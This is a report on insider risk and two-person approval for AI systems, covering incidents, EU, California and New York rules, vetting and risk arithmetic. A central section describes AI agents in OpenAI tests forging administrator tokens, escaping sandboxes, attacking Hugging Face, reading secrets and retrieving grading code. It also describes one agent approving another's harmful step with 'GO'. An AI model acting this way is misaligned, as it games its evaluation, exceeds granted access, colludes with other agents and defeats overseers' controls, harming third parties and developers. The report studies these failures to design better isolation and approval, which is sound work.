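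In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving each other notes in the store. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the shared credential let them write files, so they did not need to break in. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in the store to turn that credential into an administrator token, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. An alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered the compromise on 5 July, after the agents' activity took the store offline. It rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential and restarted the tests on 7 July.

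By the next day agents were leaving notes again, this time without using a credential, and had found another route to the internet. They turned to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they thought they might find material about their tests. Between 10 and 13 July they exploited flaws in the platform's software and used credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

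METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most could already produce their flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

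On 19 July, agents running a second unreleased model found material for the store's signing key in a part of the store that anyone could read. The material was left over from earlier break-ins, and the agents used it to make a new administrator token. That same day, agents became administrators of a research cluster and read 956 secrets (the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems), including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of agents escaping their test environments.

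OpenAI later said that five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). OpenAI's August report described agents taking control of parts of a live test, but did not mention the grading code.

The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is better than the evidence for the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the 19 July attack, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word about it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Fortune (2026) reports criticism of the short visit and narrow scope. METR wrote that OpenAI had invited the team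 back twice to see more data, and that every redaction important to its conclusions was marked.

### The boundaries between the agents and the grader

Testing an agent involves two duties, doing the task and grading it, and the agent should have no access to the grading. Several boundaries should have kept OpenAI's agents away from the systems that graded them.

| Boundary | What it should have kept apart | What agents did |
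|---|---|---|
| Between test runs | Agents working on separate tasks | Shared findings and credentials through the package store |
| Inside the package store | Installing software and administering the store | Obtained or forged administrator tokens |
| Around the sandbox | An agent's commands and the machine underneath | Took full control of the machine |
| Around each machine | One machine and the rest of the cluster | Became administrators of the cluster |
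| Around stored secrets | The cluster and the keys to other systems | Read 956 secrets |
| Around the grader | An agent's answers and the settings and code used to mark them | Changed settings and retrieved grading code |

The package store weakened several of these boundaries at once because every sandbox could reach it and it could reach the internet. Its signing key was the most powerful credential, since anyone who held it could make a new administrator token whenever OpenAI revoked the last one. Agents stole the key on 13 July. Replacing it would have made the stolen copy useless, but OpenAI did not discover the theft until its investigation after the alert on 19 July.

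If the package store itself had enforced a rule requiring two people to approve each new administrator, agents could have bypassed it, because they could run their own commands inside the store and forge tokens that it accepted. Compartmentalisation would have been more useful. OpenAI could have given each run its own copy of the store and deleted it afterwards, so that agents had nowhere to leave notes or keys.

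The grader could also have run in a separate account that shared no credentials with the test cluster. When an agent finished, the grader would collect its answer from the sandbox, which could not open a connection to the grader. An agent that took over the whole test cluster could still submit a false answer, but could not change how the grader marked it. Some agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts, so the grader should rely on records that the agents cannot write to.

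### OpenAI's changes to access and isolation

After 19 July, OpenAI cut the research sandboxes off from the package store and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack and moved the weights to restricted storage.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the longer-term changes, some of which were still in progress. High-risk code has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations. It also promised tighter control of access to model weights, closer monitoring of permissions and control-plane activity, and clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

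The most important change for separation of duties is a set of controls meant to prevent workloads from altering their own network boundaries. An agent that can edit its own safeguards both does the work and decides what limits apply to it. The controls also cover services that agents have compromised, the route the agents used to get out in July.

Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI paused some of its work and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. The need for better isolation grew in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's next model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

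OpenAI did not list a separate identity for each agent among its changes. It is also unclear who would decide what each agent may do. In the public documents they examined, Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the policies that set agents' access. They found someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have people in these roles without saying so, but outsiders can't check whether the person who sets an agent's limits is independent of the team that wants the agent's work finished.

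### Why copies of a model are not independent approvers

Suppose the insurer has one agent write changes to its chatbot's system prompt and another agent, running the same model, approve them. The log would show two identities and two decisions, but an argument that misleads one agent will probably mislead the other because they have the same weights. Both agents also have any bad habits the model acquired in training.

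OpenAI found that the model that drove the July attack had a habit of probing systems outside its task. The model had earned rewards for this in some training tasks, and it did so more often during one training run. Every agent running the finished model started from the same weights.

One exchange on the message board resembled two-party approval, but the approving agent had no authority over Hugging Face's computers and belonged to the same group that was trying to get into them. An agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused, and its reasoning included the line "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". The second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

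Copies of the same model do not always agree, because they see different information and their output is partly random. Some agents that found the board refused to join the attack. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea. A second copy could therefore catch some errors, especially if it has separate instructions and sees only the request.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its auto-review system on records from the attack. The system uses one model to check another model's riskier commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is encouraging, but the agents had no reviewer when they produced those records, so the experiments didn't test whether they could evade one.

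Disagreement between copies becomes a weakness if an agent can choose its approver. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of approving a harmful request, an agent that can ask 100 copies has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that approves (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 700 copies, the chance is 99.9 percent. The platform should therefore choose the approver and treat a refusal as final.

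A different model from the same developer may not be independent enough to approve an agent's requests. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents that forged a new token on 19 July ran on a third OpenAI model. None of these agents was an official approver, so their actions don't show how they would have judged a request. But a developer may train all its models on similar data with similar methods, and they may fail in similar ways.

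### When an agent uses an employee's token

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's token. Suppose Ruth, the insurer's administrator, has a coding agent that has its own account in the prompt repository and can also use her logged-in browser. The agent could propose a change under its own name and approve it under hers. The repository would accept the change because the author and approver have different names, even though Ruth never read it.

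If the agent has only Ruth's token, it cannot approve its own proposals in a repository that requires a different approver. But the log attributes everything the agent does to Ruth, and revoking the token also stops her work. A credential shared by many agents has the same drawbacks as an account shared by a vendor's contractors.

The insurer should instead give each agent a separate identity that it creates for one task and deletes when the task ends. The log would record the agent, the model it runs on and the employee who started it. The agent would receive only the permissions its task needs, and never any that the employee lacks. If it misbehaved, the security team could revoke its access without interrupting other agents or Ruth.

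An agent's identity should never count as an approver or have permission to create credentials. To stop an agent from approving changes as Ruth, the platform could require her to tap a physical security key for each approval, as Maya did in the example about model weights. An agent on Ruth's laptop can't tap the key, but it could show her a harmless change while submitting a different one. Ruth should read and approve the change on a separate device that the agent can't control.

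A team other than the one using the agent should own its safeguards, including its network limits, its monitoring and, during a test, the grader. The agent may suggest changes to these safeguards but should have no write access to them. Separate ownership also protects against the agent's users, who may want to loosen a limit that slows them down.

For the second party, the insurer can use a person or a system that has little in common with the agent. A model from another developer is a better choice than a second copy of the agent, though the two models may share much of their training text. Some decisions don't need a model. A simple program can reject every request to create an administrator during an evaluation, and unlike a model, it can't be persuaded by a message containing the word "GO".

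Agents that can find unknown flaws may still get around these controls by forging another identity or taking over the software that enforces approval rules. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models will try to attack the controls, and to use several independent ones. The approval service should therefore run on machines that agents cannot reach, with its signing key in a dedicated device, as in the design for Lilli.

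### Nadella's proposal and the speed of agents

The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft's chief executive argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. This approach is sensible because it does not depend on knowing what a model is trying to do, which can be hard to establish. METR had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts to work out why the July agents had attacked Hugging Face.

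People may not be able to keep pace with agents. The agents on the main message board posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies' published controls, questioning whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act, and whether people can review code as fast as agents change it.

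The objection is convincing if a person has to approve everything an agent does, but much weaker if only a few powerful actions need approval. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and a person could have reviewed 22 requests in an afternoon. Companies could require human approval to create an administrator, change a grader, open a route to the internet or copy model weights, and let agents do everything else inside a well-isolated sandbox.

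This doesn't solve the problem for ordinary code, which agents may produce faster than people can read it. Companies will probably have to rely on automated review for much of that code, so it will matter more that the reviewing system is independent. They can still keep people in charge of the much smaller amount of code that enforces permissions and safeguards.

Nadella's stop rule is easier to apply quickly because one person can act alone, but that person still has to decide to use it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the evaluation and advised that it could continue. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03 UTC. The 956 secrets were read at 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37.

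For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the first alert had counted as severe, staff following this rule would have paused the tests by about 12:33 on 19 July, two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

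In the Bedrock intrusion of November 2025, the attacker had full administrator rights after 11 minutes, so even a 30-minute delay would have been too long. For agents with access to sensitive systems, it would be safer for software to pause the run as soon as a severe alert arrives, and for two people to approve restarting it. A false alarm would then waste some computing time and delay the research.

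## What laws and official codes require

Anthropic chose to require two people's approval for access to its model weights, although no law obliged it to. Since then, the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on the security of the most advanced AI models. All three cover insiders, but none requires a second person to approve any action on an AI platform.

### The EU's code of practice

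The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. To help companies comply, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

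The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's security rules, which the experts who led the drafting expected to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The code's definition of an insider threat covers hostile acts by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, planted spies and models that copy their own weights. OpenAI's July agents would fit this definition. A signatory that excluded everyone able to request access to the weights, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025, would have trouble reconciling that exclusion with the definition.

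Several of the listed safeguards address failures described earlier. Signatories restrict account sharing, which may be how the Discord group reached Mythos. They keep a register of every device that stores the weights, raise an alert if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, and check at least every six months that only the necessary people and programs have access. They inspect data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised devices. They also run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change the weights or manage the systems that control access to them. A signatory may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective.

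The listed requirements do not include multi-party approval, so a company could authorise 30 people, review who is authorised twice a year, and let any one of them open the weights alone.

The code divides authority among executives. Under the arrangement it treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors the company's risk management may not also run research or product development. This makes it harder for a head of product to approve a dangerous release, but it does not limit what an engineer with an administrator token can do.

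Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes its security measures and includes the system prompt. If someone steals the weights, the signatory normally has five days from learning of the theft to report it. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

### SB 53 in California

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect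 unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

"Internal or external" applies equally to a dishonest engineer and a thief with the engineer's credential. "Modification" goes beyond theft, so it would include the kind of damage that Tian's former colleagues allege at ByteDance. "Unreleased" is less clear, because the law doesn't define it. It most naturally means weights that the company has not published, which would include those behind a chatbot with millions of users. If it meant only the weights of models not yet on sale, the duty would end when the model launched.

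SB 53 requires a company to describe its practices but sets no minimum standard for them. If a company promises two-person approval and then lets a director skip it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under this law, the attorney general cannot enforce a safeguard the company never promised. The law therefore gives voluntary commitments some force, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut them. Companies may redact details to protect their own security, so the public may not learn which actions need a second person's approval.

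Developers have 15 days to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, to the state, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

SB 53 may help an approver under pressure. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report that their company has broken the law, which includes breaking its own framework. An engineer whose manager insisted on opening the weights without approval could report it to the attorney general. The protection does not cover contractors, because late amendments removed them.

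### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeats California's wording on weights and applies the same thresholds, but it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

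A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, funded by the large developers. The office can make rules, and might use that power to require more from developers on insider misuse. The Act does not require an outside audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text also omits whistleblower protection.

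The version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that legislators passed in June 2025 went further by including unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model" among reportable incidents. An incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt, but it had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

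The Discord group used Mythos Preview, a model that could write working attacks, without authorisation. Anthropic might have had to report this under the June text, but it would not have to under the final text because nobody is known to have been injured.

A usable rate of insider misuse depends on counting the cases that harmed nobody, and both states' narrower definition leaves out most of them. The narrower definition could keep a small office from being overwhelmed by reports of minor lapses, and companies save work when two states use the same terms.

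### Guidance from NIST and the UK government

NIST is adapting its control catalogue to AI through overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls for one kind of system, with added guidance, so that an organisation need not work through the whole catalogue. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (NIST, 2025), opened for comment in August 2025, announced plans for overlays covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

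The overlay for developers matters most for insiders at AI companies. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) still described a related mapping of controls to developers' practices as dependent on resources. The predictive overlay had reached an annotated outline, which NIST intended to turn into two formal reports. The outline's incomplete list of controls omits separation of duties and dual authorisation. NIST could easily fix this by specifying in the overlays that dual authorisation applies to exporting weights, loosening filters and changing a live system prompt. Private companies could still ignore it, because NIST's catalogue binds federal agencies, not them.

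The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it applies to almost any business that builds or runs an AI system. It would cover McKinsey and the insurer in our example, while the EU code and the American laws would cover them only if they trained an enormous model of their own. Developers who follow the UK code must separate the environments where they build and tune models, and enforce least privilege there. The code recommends, but does not require, that they log changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the model works. The ETSI standard mentioned in connection with Lilli grew out of this code and also recommends the log without requiring it.

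### Stolen weights and altered safeguards

| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | Binding | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Weights protected | Yes, with listed safeguards | Company describes its own practices | Company describes its own practices in detail | Proportionate protection if they are confidential |
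| Changes to safeguards protected | Indirectly | Only changes to weights | Only changes to weights | Log of prompt changes recommended |
| Insiders named | Yes, including managers and AI models | Yes, as "internal" parties | Yes, as "internal" parties | Not in its access rules |
| Multi-party approval named | No | No | No | Not in its access rules |
| Outside check required | For most model tests; for security only if in-house expertise is inadequate | No | No | Independent testers recommended |

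The rules focus much more on the theft of weights than on tampering with prompts and filters. This is easiest to measure in the EU code, whose sections on protecting weights, limiting access to them and guarding against insiders contain 14 objectives. Twelve concern who or what can reach or copy the weights, one is to train staff to recognise insider threats, and one is to reduce sabotage by checking training data for signs of tampering. None covers who may edit a system prompt or switch off a filter.

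Other parts of the code narrow the gap a little. Filters must withstand attack, although the examples given are jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and further training, not an administrator who can delete the filters. When signatories test their safeguards, they must also consider whether anyone has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" them, which a conscientious company would take to include its own staff. But the background checks apply to people with access to the weights, so an employee who can only edit prompts might never have one.

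The American laws define a weight as a number that training adjusts, which excludes system prompts and external filters. The laws could still apply indirectly if a company's framework relies on a filter to block advice on biological weapons and an employee turns the filter off, because the company may then have violated its framework. But the frameworks cover only catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Grok's replies about South Africa fell far below that threshold, as would an insurance chatbot that recommends the wrong dose.

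Some of this imbalance is reasonable, since a company can restore a prompt but can't recover stolen weights. The argument is weaker for filters that block help with weapons, because restoring a filter doesn't take back dangerous instructions a user has already received. Those filters deserve the same protection as the weights, including a second approver for any change that loosens them.

### How precise the companies' promises are

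California and New York will hold companies to their own frameworks, so a vague framework leaves little to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall can't be due to unsolved technical problems.

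These scores cover all of risk management. The risk treatment score is the closest to a security score, and it combines protection against model theft with safeguards against misuse. Its median was 21 percent.

Stelling and colleagues found that companies often qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. An approval rule that doesn't name the approvers has the same weakness. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic's framework described a dedicated senior risk officer in detail.

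A low score doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, because the researchers scored what each document promised, not what staff did. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A company may enforce strict approval without publishing the rule, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the scoring. But regulators who enforce a published framework, like the researchers, can only hold a company to what it wrote.

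Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement would now apply to a change like Anthropic's 2025 footnote on insiders if the change were material.

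### Reports on internal use

Companies often use their best models internally for weeks before outsiders can. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Employees may also have versions without the usual safety training or filters, so a dishonest employee could do more harm than a customer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. Both laws let the developer decide most of what the summaries contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report that would meet the requirements of both states and the EU. The report would cover misbehaving AI and malicious insiders, and assess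 the means, motive and opportunity of each.

For insiders, *means* is how much more harm a person could do with the internal model than with a public one. *Motive* covers how the company vets its staff and what security violations it has recorded. *Opportunity* includes how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors them and what stops them from misusing that access. These details would fill gaps in companies' public accounts. Anthropic, for example, has not published how many people can request access to its weights. The report would be more useful if it also gave how many requests approvers refused and how often anyone used emergency access.

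A report on weak points would help an insider exploit them, so Delaney and colleagues want the section on insiders to go to regulators in a confidential annex. That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a regulator that stores every developer's annex together becomes an attractive target. The regulator should keep the annexes in separate compartments, as developers should with their weights. A confidential report also can't reassure the public, who have to trust that someone competent reads it.

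Another objection is that each company reports on itself. A false statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework can bring a penalty, but the laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. An honest team may not know about an old account that can still access the model weights. The simulated attacks that Amodei wants could find such an account, although they cost more and happen less often than a quarterly form.

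Delaney and colleagues mostly set aside outside attackers unless they collude with an insider, because they argue that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one. This is a mistake if it leads companies to report only on disloyal staff, since someone who steals an engineer's credential has the same opportunities as the engineer and doesn't need the engineer's cooperation. The suggested indicators cover part of this gap by including defences against social engineering (manipulating staff into giving up access).

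### Vetting people with access

Governments and companies could also try to keep dangerous people away from sensitive systems. The EU code already calls for background checks. Gekker and colleagues go further and group vetting with measures that need cooperation between government and industry, such as sharing classified intelligence about threats. A company checking a job applicant can confirm past employers and look for convictions, but only a government is likely to know that the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. However, the ten most important priorities their experts listed include two hardware protections for model weights but not vetting.

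Past cases give mixed support for background checks. Snowden had passed the American government's checks. Linwei Ding negotiated with a Chinese start-up while he worked at Google, so a check at hiring would have come too early, and only a repeated one might have caught it. An ordinary background check would not have predicted that Tian would sabotage a colleague's computing jobs over the allocation of GPUs. Vetting account holders also does not protect against someone who steals an account.

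Cost and hiring are serious objections to vetting widely. Suppose a company checks 2,000 people, one of whom would go on to misuse their access, and the check catches 80 percent of such people but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 40 innocent employees and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the person who would misuse their access. Investigating or rejecting those 40 takes time and loses good engineers, some of whom would go to a competitor that asks fewer questions. If the company checks only the 50 people who can reach the weights, it should expect one false alarm.

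Foreign staff would bear most of the burden. AI companies recruit worldwide, but full American security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so requiring one for access to weights would exclude many researchers for their nationality rather than their conduct. Even a less strict check tends to treat relatives and friends abroad as a warning sign, as prosecutors did with Alfozan's Saudi contacts, although the judge found too little evidence of spying.

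Foreign governments pressure people through their families, and an employee under such pressure may want a confidential way to tell the company. A reasonable policy would vet the few people who can copy model weights, change the most important filters, or administer the approval system. It would repeat the check every few years and let people appeal. It should judge conduct and specific conflicts of interest rather than nationality. The company would still need a second person to approve that group's actions, because the check will sometimes clear someone it shouldn't.

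## What the cases have in common, and how much a second approver helps

No law on AI models specifies which actions need a second person, so companies have to choose. The incidents described so far give some idea of where a second approver would have been worthwhile.

| Incident | Who acted | Access used | Policy overridden | How it came to light | Remedy missing or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
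| Google documents, 2022–23 | An engineer | Permission to read the files for work | Confidentiality | A later upload, then an event in Beijing | Limits on uploads to personal accounts |
| ByteDance training runs, 2024 | An intern; the extent is disputed | A shared cluster | Other teams' control of their runs | Staff investigated failing runs | Least privilege, review of shared files |
| Azure OpenAI, 2024 | Storm-2139, a group of outsiders | Stolen API keys | Microsoft's content rules | Microsoft found a stolen key in use | Better protection of keys |
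| Grok, February 2025 | An employee | Ability to change the live prompt | Expected confirmation by a colleague | Users on X | Enforced review |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Review of prompt changes | Users on X | Review existed, and someone got round it |
| AWS account, November 2025 | An outsider | An exposed credential, then administrator rights | Limits on what that credential could do | Researchers at Sysdig | Least privilege, review of new code |
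| McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026 | A security firm's AI agent | A flaw in the chat software | None known; prompts reportedly writable | The firm reported it | Prompts kept apart from user data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor and online acquaintances | The contractor's permission | The list of approved users | Apparently a reporter | Separate permission for each model |
| OpenAI's tests, June–July 2026 | AI agents | A shared credential, then forged tokens | Isolation of the tests | A system failure, then an alert | Separate stores, faster response to alerts |
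| OpenAI meeting room, September 2026 | An engineer, allegedly | Physical entry | Rules on who could enter | A search of the room | Physical access control |

### Where a second approver would have mattered

An enforced approval rule would probably have stopped three of these ten incidents: the two changes to Grok's prompt and the AWS intrusion, in which the attacker had to replace a program's code. This count may be too high, because eWeek reported that reviewers missed the February change to Grok. If so, xAI already had a second person checking changes, and that check failed to stop one of the three incidents.

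Approval might have limited three more cases. ByteDance could have required it for changes to shared software, Google for uploads to personal storage, and Anthropic for each contractor's use of Mythos. Approval would have done little in the remaining four cases, because the harmful acts would not have passed through an approval system. They were an ordinary request for an image, a command sent straight to a database, a forged token and a device behind a television.

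More of the cases involved excess access than lacked a second approval. At ByteDance and McKinsey, in OpenAI's test cluster and the AWS account, and probably in the Mythos case, a person or program could reach things the task did not require. The main exception is Google's engineer, who needed to read much of what he copied.

In at least four cases, people outside the company noticed the problem first. Grok's replies were public, so users could see that something was wrong. Copying files is much harder to notice, and Google took about nineteen months to find the first uploads. A company that relies on its users to report tampering will therefore learn about changes in a chatbot's behavior long before it learns about stolen files.

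No case in the table includes a proven deletion of a customer's guardrail, although a single command can delete one. This may mean that thieves prefer free computing time, or that companies don't publish such incidents. The table also lists only failures, because it doesn't make the news when a colleague refuses a suspicious request, so the cases cannot show how often approval works.

### Twenty administrators

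A simple calculation can show which assumptions matter most. The numbers below are invented and do not estimate the risk at any company.

Suppose a platform has twenty administrators, each with an independent 1 percent chance per year of becoming compromised, either by turning dishonest or by having their account stolen. Suppose also that each compromised administrator attempts one harmful action and cooperates with any others who are compromised.

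The chance that none of the twenty administrators misuses their access or has their credentials stolen in a year is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8 percent. If one administrator can act alone, the yearly risk to the platform is therefore 18.2 percent.

With a two-person rule, harm requires at least two compromised administrators, provided that honest colleagues refuse every bad request. The chance that exactly one of the twenty administrators is compromised is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5 percent (B). Subtracting the chances of none and exactly one from 100 percent leaves about a 1.7 percent chance that two or more are compromised (C).

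Each later row in the table changes one assumption in the two-person rule and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Formula | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator can act alone | 1 − 0.99²⁰ | 18.2% |
| Two must agree, and honest approvers refuse every bad request | C = 1 − 0.99²⁰ − B | 1.7% |
| There is also a 1% chance of a shared failure that compromises everyone | 0.01 + 0.99 × C | 2.7% |
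| Two of the twenty have emergency access without approval | (1 − 0.99²) + 0.99² × D | 3.3% |
| Honest approvers accept half of all bad requests | C + 0.5 × B | 9.9% |

In the emergency-access row, D is the chance that at least two of the other eighteen people are compromised: 1 − 0.99¹⁸ − 18 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁷, or 1.4 percent. The two people who can skip approval account for about 60 percent of the risk in that row.

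A shared failure could be a flaw in the approval software, a stolen signing key or an instruction from a chief executive. A 1 percent chance of such a failure raises the risk by more than half, and a stricter two-person rule would not remove that added risk.

Careless approval weakens the rule the most. If honest colleagues accept half of an attacker's requests, the rule removes less than half of the original risk. The calculation also assumes that an attacker gets only one attempt. An attacker who can ask three honest colleagues in turn has an 87.5 percent chance that at least one accepts, which raises the yearly risk to 16.1 percent.

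A company could require a third person. If every honest approver still accepts half of all bad requests, this lowers the risk from 9.9 to 5.0 percent. Keeping two people and training approvers until they accept only a fifth of bad requests would have the same effect. Training is probably better, because the calculation assumes that approvers make mistakes independently, and a person who sees that a colleague has approved a request may read it less carefully.

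Cutting the number of administrators also reduces the risk. Five administrators who can each act alone produce a yearly risk of 4.9 percent, about half that of twenty administrators with careless approvers. Adding equally careless approvers to the group of five lowers its risk to 2.5 percent.

The model's figure of 1.7 percent could be too high, because two dishonest employees may never discover each other. It could also be too low, because a thief who sends the same fake login page to the whole team may trick several people at once. The real chance that an administrator is compromised is also unknown, so the comparison between the rows is more useful than any single percentage.

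### How often approvers catch a bad request

The best long-running evidence comes from studies of code review. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs, but also a study in which 54 to 56 percent of reviews missed bugs.

Reviewers miss security flaws too. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Chromium OS, a Google operating system whose project requires code review. The researchers identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 239 defects that got through review. They found the two groups by different searches, so these figures do not give a reliable failure rate.

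In a controlled test, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022, *Less is More*) gave 150 developers a code change with two planted flaws. One flaw wrote private data into an error message, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the developers given no special instructions, 3 percent found the first flaw and 21 percent found the second. The participants were mostly working programmers, and many said afterwards that they had been checking the code's structure or didn't know enough about security.

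Growing volume makes this worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI tools came to write most of its code. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while about half received an approval with no comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the level at the start of 2024 on AI-assisted changes, and to 46 percent on other changes.

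A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, programmers did not have to undo a larger share of changes as reviewers commented less, which suggests that much of the lost commentary had little effect on ordinary quality. This is weak reassurance about sabotage, because programmers undo changes that visibly break something, and a dishonest administrator would try to avoid that.

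Permission prompts from AI tools are a closer comparison, because the person has to accept or refuse a specific action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

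Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result because it was about to replace most prompts with that check. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where accepting a command could not damage anything they cared about.

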